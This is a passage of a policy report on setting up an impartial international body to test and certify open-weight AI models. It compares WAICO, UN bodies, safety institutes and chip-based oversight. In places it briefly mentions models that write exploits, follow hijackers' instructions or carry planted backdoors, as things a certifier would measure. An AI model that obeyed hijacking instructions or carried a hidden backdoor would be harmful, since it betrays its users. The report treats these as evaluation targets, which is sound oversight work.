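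The people who know most about testing large models have often worked for the companies that build them. If the certifier excluded all of them, it might not find the 50 evaluators and security specialists it needs. It could instead bar staff from working on a former employer's models for two years and require them to sell any shares in AI companies. Evaluators should also disclose close relatives' jobs and wait a year before joining a company whose model they have tested. The same rules should apply to former government officials, because if they covered only former company employees, the certifier could be staffed largely by people on leave from CAISI or a Chinese ministry.

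Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Curi reports that some people consider this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. But they can review each other's open-weight models without permission. The certifier should accept evidence from such rivals and verify it independently before acting on it.

### Whether to publish disagreements

The same letter asks companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ. Reporting these differences would be useful in a certificate. If two laboratories find that a model writes exploits in 12 and 14 of 100 cases and a third finds 30, a buyer should see all three figures and the third laboratory's explanation. An average of 19 would fall just below the limit of a ministry that accepts 20, and would hide the third laboratory's higher result, which is a reason for caution.

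It is less clear whether the certifier should name dissenting evaluators. The International Court of Justice publishes its judges' votes and dissents. The EU's Court of Justice does not, which makes it harder for a government to find out how its own national voted. The sanctions on International Criminal Court judges would give evaluators reason to prefer secrecy. But secrecy would also hide whether the Indian and Brazilian members of a panel always sided with their governments.

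The certifier could publish every panel member's name and interests, the vote count and the full argument of anyone who disagreed. It could keep individual votes secret until the members' terms end. Researchers could then check the votes for national patterns, though only several years after the decisions. A government could still press its citizens on the panel to reveal how they voted, so members should probably serve one long term and have a guaranteed job or pension afterwards.

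### Neutral states have interests too

A country that belongs to neither camp may still have a stake in whether a model is certified. Cheung and Wang report that Singapore's national AI program built one of its models on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore led much of the joint testing described earlier and would be an obvious member, but a serious fault in Qwen would embarrass Singapore's own project. France would have a similar conflict over the French developer Mistral. Other governments might trade a vote for American investment or a Chinese loan. The 43 abstentions in the Bustani case suggest that many countries would rather avoid a fight with a great power than defend an international official.

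The certifier could bar a laboratory from testing models that its own government develops or has built on, and rely on disclosure for other interests. It couldn't exclude every country with an interest, because developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, and hardly any government could be sure that it used none of them. It would help if members had conflicting interests and could repeat each other's tests. Singapore might be too lenient with Qwen, for example, but France would be glad to find a competitor's faults.

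A bias that the members share would be harder to correct. Nearly all of them would use open models, and a ministry that has just spent two years installing one doesn't want to learn that it must be replaced. Members might therefore choose lenient tests or delay delisting a model, even without pressure from Washington or Beijing. The certifier would need outsiders to catch this bias. It could give laboratories outside its membership, including American and Chinese ones, part of the $5 million for reruns and blind trials, and let them publish whatever they find.

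## Existing and proposed bodies compared

No existing organization comes close to this design, but several have members, money or testers that a certifier would need. In late 2026 the main candidates looked like this:

| Body | Main job | Members | Money | Technical staff | Power to test models | Exposure to the two powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Training, AI development, coordination of rules | 38 founding members | Dues, gifts, project income | None announced | None listed in its agreement | China proposed it and hosts it |
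| UN scientific panel on AI | A yearly summary of research | 40 experts | UN support and voluntary gifts | The experts, part-time | None | The US voted against appointing it |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI | Meetings between governments | Open to all UN members | UN support and voluntary gifts | None | None | Both powers have a seat |
| ITU | Telecommunications standards | 194 countries, plus companies | Dues from countries and companies | Engineers, many employed by members | Could publish requirements and invite evaluations | Companies from both write drafts |
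| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods | Nine countries and the EU | Each government pays for its own institute | Strong, above all in Britain | Members test models, but the network certifies nothing | The US belongs and China doesn't |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Voluntary guidance, a planned safety network | 11 countries | National budgets | Mostly in Singapore | None | Members lean both ways |
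| India's AI Safety Institute | Research and tests for Indian conditions | One country | Indian government | Universities and research centers | Can test any open model | Closer to the US |
| Latin American cooperation | Joint declarations, a shared language model | Varies by project | National budgets and grants | Small public and university teams | None | Members lean both ways |

The safety institutes test models, but their network is small and consists mostly of American allies. The bodies with the most members don't do any testing. Kenya is the only country in both the safety institutes' network and WAICO.

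### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and a year later China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Eight more have since joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a briefing from a European office that monitors Chinese standards. Of the 37 members it lists, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran, but not India or any G7 country. Members have about 40% of the world's population, less than the Chinese estimate of nearly half cited in the briefing, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

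The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. China's ratification in November was the first, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so two more were still needed.

The agreement gives WAICO six functions: matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, helping members build skills, coordinating their rules and technical standards, encouraging joint research and open-source work, supporting UN efforts, and cooperating with other international bodies. Testing and certification aren't among them. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarizes an analysis in which a Chinese research institute expects WAICO to coordinate how countries classify the risks of large models. WAICO could probably also set up a testing laboratory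 and charge for its work without amending the agreement, because its Council may create subsidiary bodies and the organization may earn money from projects.

China has little formal control. The Council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting. At least two-thirds of all members must attend. If the 29 original signatories were the only members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, which is just under two-thirds.) The rules would work badly if few countries ratified. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and one could decide alone if the other abstained.

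China would have more influence through money and location. Members' dues will follow the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, where the top class pays 50 units and the lowest ordinary class pays one. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 members averaged three, China would supply about 31% of the dues, three times the 10% cap suggested earlier for a certifier. The Council may also accept gifts from companies, provided the gifts don't distort the organization's purposes. A laboratory that took money from Moonshot would have trouble convincing people that its tests of Moonshot's Kimi models were impartial.

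### The arguments over WAICO

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Any state may join. President Xi Jinping presented it as a response to requests from developing countries, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

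China also plans to offer some 5,000 training places through centers it will run with groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks Washington's abrupt changes of policy make China look like the steadier partner. The June 2026 order supports this argument, but China's own plans for export controls weaken it.

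One critic, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, told CEIAS that WAICO could make state control of information seem normal, because institutions shape accepted practice by training officials and setting technical standards. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) expects China to use WAICO to coordinate positions before UN meetings, and warns that a Chinese model might censor content about the right to protest wherever people run it. Basu also wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's new institution. Dozens signed up two months later, though governments may sign up for the free training without supporting China's rules.

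Some experts expect both benefits and drawbacks. Shinan Hao, a Shanghai academic quoted in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, compares China's AI program to the Belt and Road Initiative, which built ports and railways abroad while extending China's influence. SESEC considers it an open question whether members will have a real say or end up adopting Chinese standards. An early sign that they have a say would be the Council adopting a standard that Chinese companies dislike.

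WAICO's credibility as a certifier depends little on whether the critics are right about China's motives. A buyer who discounts CAISI's findings about Chinese models because CAISI is American has the same reason to discount WAICO's praise for them. A WAICO report that a Chinese model had failed would be much easier to believe. Blablová points out that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese models.

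WAICO might be more useful as a customer for certificates than as the certifier. Its members include many of the countries that would want a neutral certificate, and they could agree to ask for one when they buy AI services. The Council can give other international organizations observer status, so a separate certifier could present its results there without depending on WAICO for money or staff.

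### The UN bodies and the ITU

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and summarize research for governments without recommending policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The Dialogue, where governments discuss AI policy, first met in July 2026.

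Magliveras complains that these efforts cannot produce binding law. A certifier can work without binding law, but it needs laboratories, and neither UN body has any. The panel could still review the certifier's methods, for instance by judging whether a test of hijacking measures what it is meant to, much as independent experts assess a drug before Codex members argue about limits. Its members come from many countries and don't sell models, so their criticism would be hard to dismiss as American or Chinese. Governments could use the Dialogue to ask for a certifier, but it meets only once a year, so it couldn't supervise one.

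The ITU could probably adapt its process for evaluating 5G technologies to AI models. But companies that sell models could help draft the tests, and a single government could block any test that touched on policy. A small expert body with its own rules would be quicker than the ITU.

### Safety institutes and regional groups

The network of AI safety institutes could start testing sooner than any other body, since several members already have staff, software and experience working together. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no treaty, common budget or procedure for deciding that a model has passed. Adding these would take years, and a buyer in Islamabad would still see a group of mostly American allies. The individual institutes would be more useful as laboratories for a separate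 certifier, which could send the same model file to Britain's institute and to one in a WAICO country.

ASEAN has published a voluntary guide to AI governance, and its leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up a regional safety network. Seven of its 11 members have joined WAICO. Singapore has instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that tries to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Pax Silica has 24 signatories and is building a manufacturing hub in the Philippines (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). This division would make it hard for either China or the United States to control an ASEAN certifier. It could also make it hard for ASEAN to publish anything, because ASEAN works by consensus and one government could block a result to protect a model it favors.

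India set up its AI Safety Institute in 2025 as a group of universities and research centers. India has stayed out of WAICO, but it joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and has a long-running border dispute with China, so Chinese developers would probably not accept its institute as a neutral judge. They would have less reason to object if the institute were one of several laboratories that all had to report their results.

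Latin American governments have signed joint declarations on AI, and Chile's national AI center led work on Latam-GPT, a regional language model built on Meta's Llama. The teams behind Latam-GPT could write good tests in Spanish and Portuguese. The region is politically divided, with Brazil in WAICO and Argentina close to Washington. The Inter-American Development Bank could require certificates in the projects it finances, but the United States holds about 30% of the bank's votes and could make such a requirement difficult to adopt.

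### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organization would agree on minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them.

The proposal's main example is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States can keep a country's airlines out if that country doesn't meet ICAO standards. Under the AI version, states would refuse to import products that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

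A country might have to put these trade restrictions into its own law to win certification. Trager and colleagues think this would help with a familiar weakness of treaties, which is that governments all want violators punished but would each rather leave it to someone else. If the restrictions applied automatically, a government would have to act to avoid punishing a violator. They concede that if a large market left the arrangement, others might follow.

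The sample standards would require licenses for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train large models, and for data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A country without enough inspectors could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but its own government would still impose any penalties.

This plan would do little for a ministry about to download Kimi. A certificate for China would show that Chinese regulators followed good procedures, but not how often Kimi follows hijackers' instructions. Import bans also work poorly on a file that anyone can copy, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They want regulators to prevent forbidden kinds of fine-tuning, which no regulator can do once the weights are public. ICAO audits governments partly because planes and crews change constantly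 and it couldn't inspect them all, whereas a certifier can test a released model directly.

The proposal could still give an international certifier information that testing can't. A national regulator can order a developer to hand over its training records and internal test results, while an international certifier can only ask for them. If a trusted body confirmed that the regulator checked those records competently, the certifier could use the regulator's findings in its fuller certificate. Smaller countries would also share the cost of inspection.

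The United States and China have the regulators that matter most, and Trager and colleagues warn that powerful states have diverging interests in AI. As one remedy, they consider reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. That might persuade both powers to join, but it would give them the influence that a non-aligned certifier is supposed to avoid.

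### Checks built into chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes a multilateral body that would oversee open models through the chips they run on. Nobody can control every copy of a file, but running a large model takes physical chips, which governments can regulate. New AI chips would contain a tamper-resistant security processor that could sign statements about what the chip had done. Gomes suggests three rules to begin with:

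- Any training run above a set size would produce a signed record of the computation it used and the chips involved.
- The most capable models would run only as registered copies, so that nobody could secretly duplicate them.
- Chips would report regularly that they were following the rules. A chip that missed a report would lose some of its abilities but would not shut down at once.

The body could also confirm that a developer had completed safety tests before release. Unusual activity would lead to closer inspection. A developer that continued to commit violations could lose its certification, and in serious cases other states might impose export controls. Regional authorities under organizations such as the African Union, ASEAN and the South American trade bloc Mercosur would do much of the checking, so that rich countries didn't run the whole system.

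After June 2026, a foreign ministry has good reason to fear a chip that can restrict itself. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the advanced chips, and whoever held the controls could use them against a political opponent or commercial rival. Gomes takes this danger seriously and cites a warning that even American allies might avoid chips with a remote off switch. Under the proposal, several parties would have to sign an order before a chip obeyed it. Public logs, expiry dates for the rules and seats for civil society groups would add protection. These precautions are sensible, but they would require the American government to let other countries hold some of the keys.

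Another weakness is that chips already in use would run for years without checks. Gomes compares this to the phase-out of ozone-damaging chemicals, where governments tolerated a transition of several years. That worked because every reduction in the chemicals helped, but one group of old chips is enough to run an AI model whose protections somebody has removed.

The rule about registered copies also conflicts with the main attraction of open models, which is that a user such as a hospital can run one without permission. A chip can prove that a developer ran a test, but not that the test was well designed.

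A certifier could check hosted services using only one part of the plan, the chip's signed statement of which weights it has loaded. This wouldn't require an off switch or any limit on what people run. The technology isn't ready for the largest models, because most secure processing still happens on ordinary processors. Gomes cites tests in which AI chips outperformed those processors by a factor of 12 on average.

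### A coalition of middle powers

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant powers and giant cloud companies. Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to pool their resources and develop advanced AI together, and were optimistic about finding researchers outside the two powers.

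Certification would be a much smaller project. If 12 countries split the $36 million budget equally, each would pay $3 million a year, about 8% of the total and within the 10% cap. They could start without waiting for a UN vote. Trager and colleagues also see a case for starting with a small group and adding members later.

But a group of like-minded democracies would consist largely of countries that rely on the United States for their defense. WAICO members might regard it as a proxy for the United States, and Washington could press its allies to drop an unwelcome result. The group's members might also be tempted to favor any models they had built together.

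A more mixed coalition would be harder to dismiss. Magliveras describes nothing in the WAICO agreement that would stop Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya or South Africa from joining another organization, and Basu finds that developing countries are willing to work with China, Europe and the United States when it suits them. Suppose the 12 founders were four WAICO members, four members of Pax Silica and four countries that belonged to neither. If adopting the budget and general rules required eight votes, no group of four could adopt them alone. The founders would probably take longer to agree than 12 close allies would, but a certificate they did agree on would carry more weight in Indonesia.

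### Objections to having a certifier at all

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Basu writes that the American AI strategy contains little about diplomacy beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and that the United States has left several groups that deal with digital rights and cybersecurity.

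A central body could be slow, as Codex was with zilpaterol, and governments that censor their own citizens would have a say in it. These are good reasons to be wary, but a certifier would control very little. Developers could release models without its permission, and if it published measurements and let states set the pass marks, no majority could impose its values on the rest.

Washington might still oppose it for commercial reasons. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser quoted by Basu, said the government wanted to make sure "the world uses the American AI stack", from chips to models, and impartial tests would sometimes favor a Chinese product. But Zweifel-Keegan cites a report that American executives feared the June order had damaged their sales pitch abroad. A good result from a neutral certifier could help Amazon or Nvidia sell services based on their open models to customers who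 no longer trust Washington's assurances. The certifier could test those models without the American government's approval, though American pressure might keep some countries from joining.

A more practical objection is that another organization is unnecessary, because national evaluators already test leading open models quickly and rival laboratories can rerun their tests.

This may well be enough for popular models and common tests in English. But national evaluators choose the questions that matter to their own governments. CAISI has no particular reason to find out whether a model gives safe medical advice in Swahili, or to warn a Kenyan hospital if the model does badly on a later test. Someone also has to notice when two laboratories have tested different copies of a model or counted failures differently, and a small ministry may have no one who can.

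The founders could therefore start with a small office that pays laboratories to rerun existing tests on the same file and publishes the results side by side. The earlier budget allowed $5 million a year for reruns and blind trials, so the office might cost a fifth or a quarter of the full program. If the comparisons met buyers' needs, the founders could save the rest of the money.

The worry about false assurance is harder to answer. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone until 2010, while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland vouched for the company's quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and the company hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants, and many of their surgeons had reasonably taken the European safety mark to mean somebody had checked the product.

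A certifier that tests the released weights would avoid that mistake, because it would examine the product itself. Buyers could still read too much into the result. A minister may hear that a model is "certified" and assume that the certificate covers the tax office's fine-tuned copy or rules out a planted backdoor. Careful wording helps only if people read it, so before issuing its first certificate, the certifier could show a draft to a few hundred procurement officials and ask them what it covered. If many answered incorrectly, it should rewrite the certificate and ask another group.

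Even a buyer who understands the certificate may use it as a reason to skip local tests. A ministry that would have installed the model untested loses nothing, but a bank that used to try each model on its own loan files could end up worse off if it stopped. Requiring a test of the finished service in the contract, as suggested earlier, would guard against this if development banks paid for the test where the buyer couldn't.
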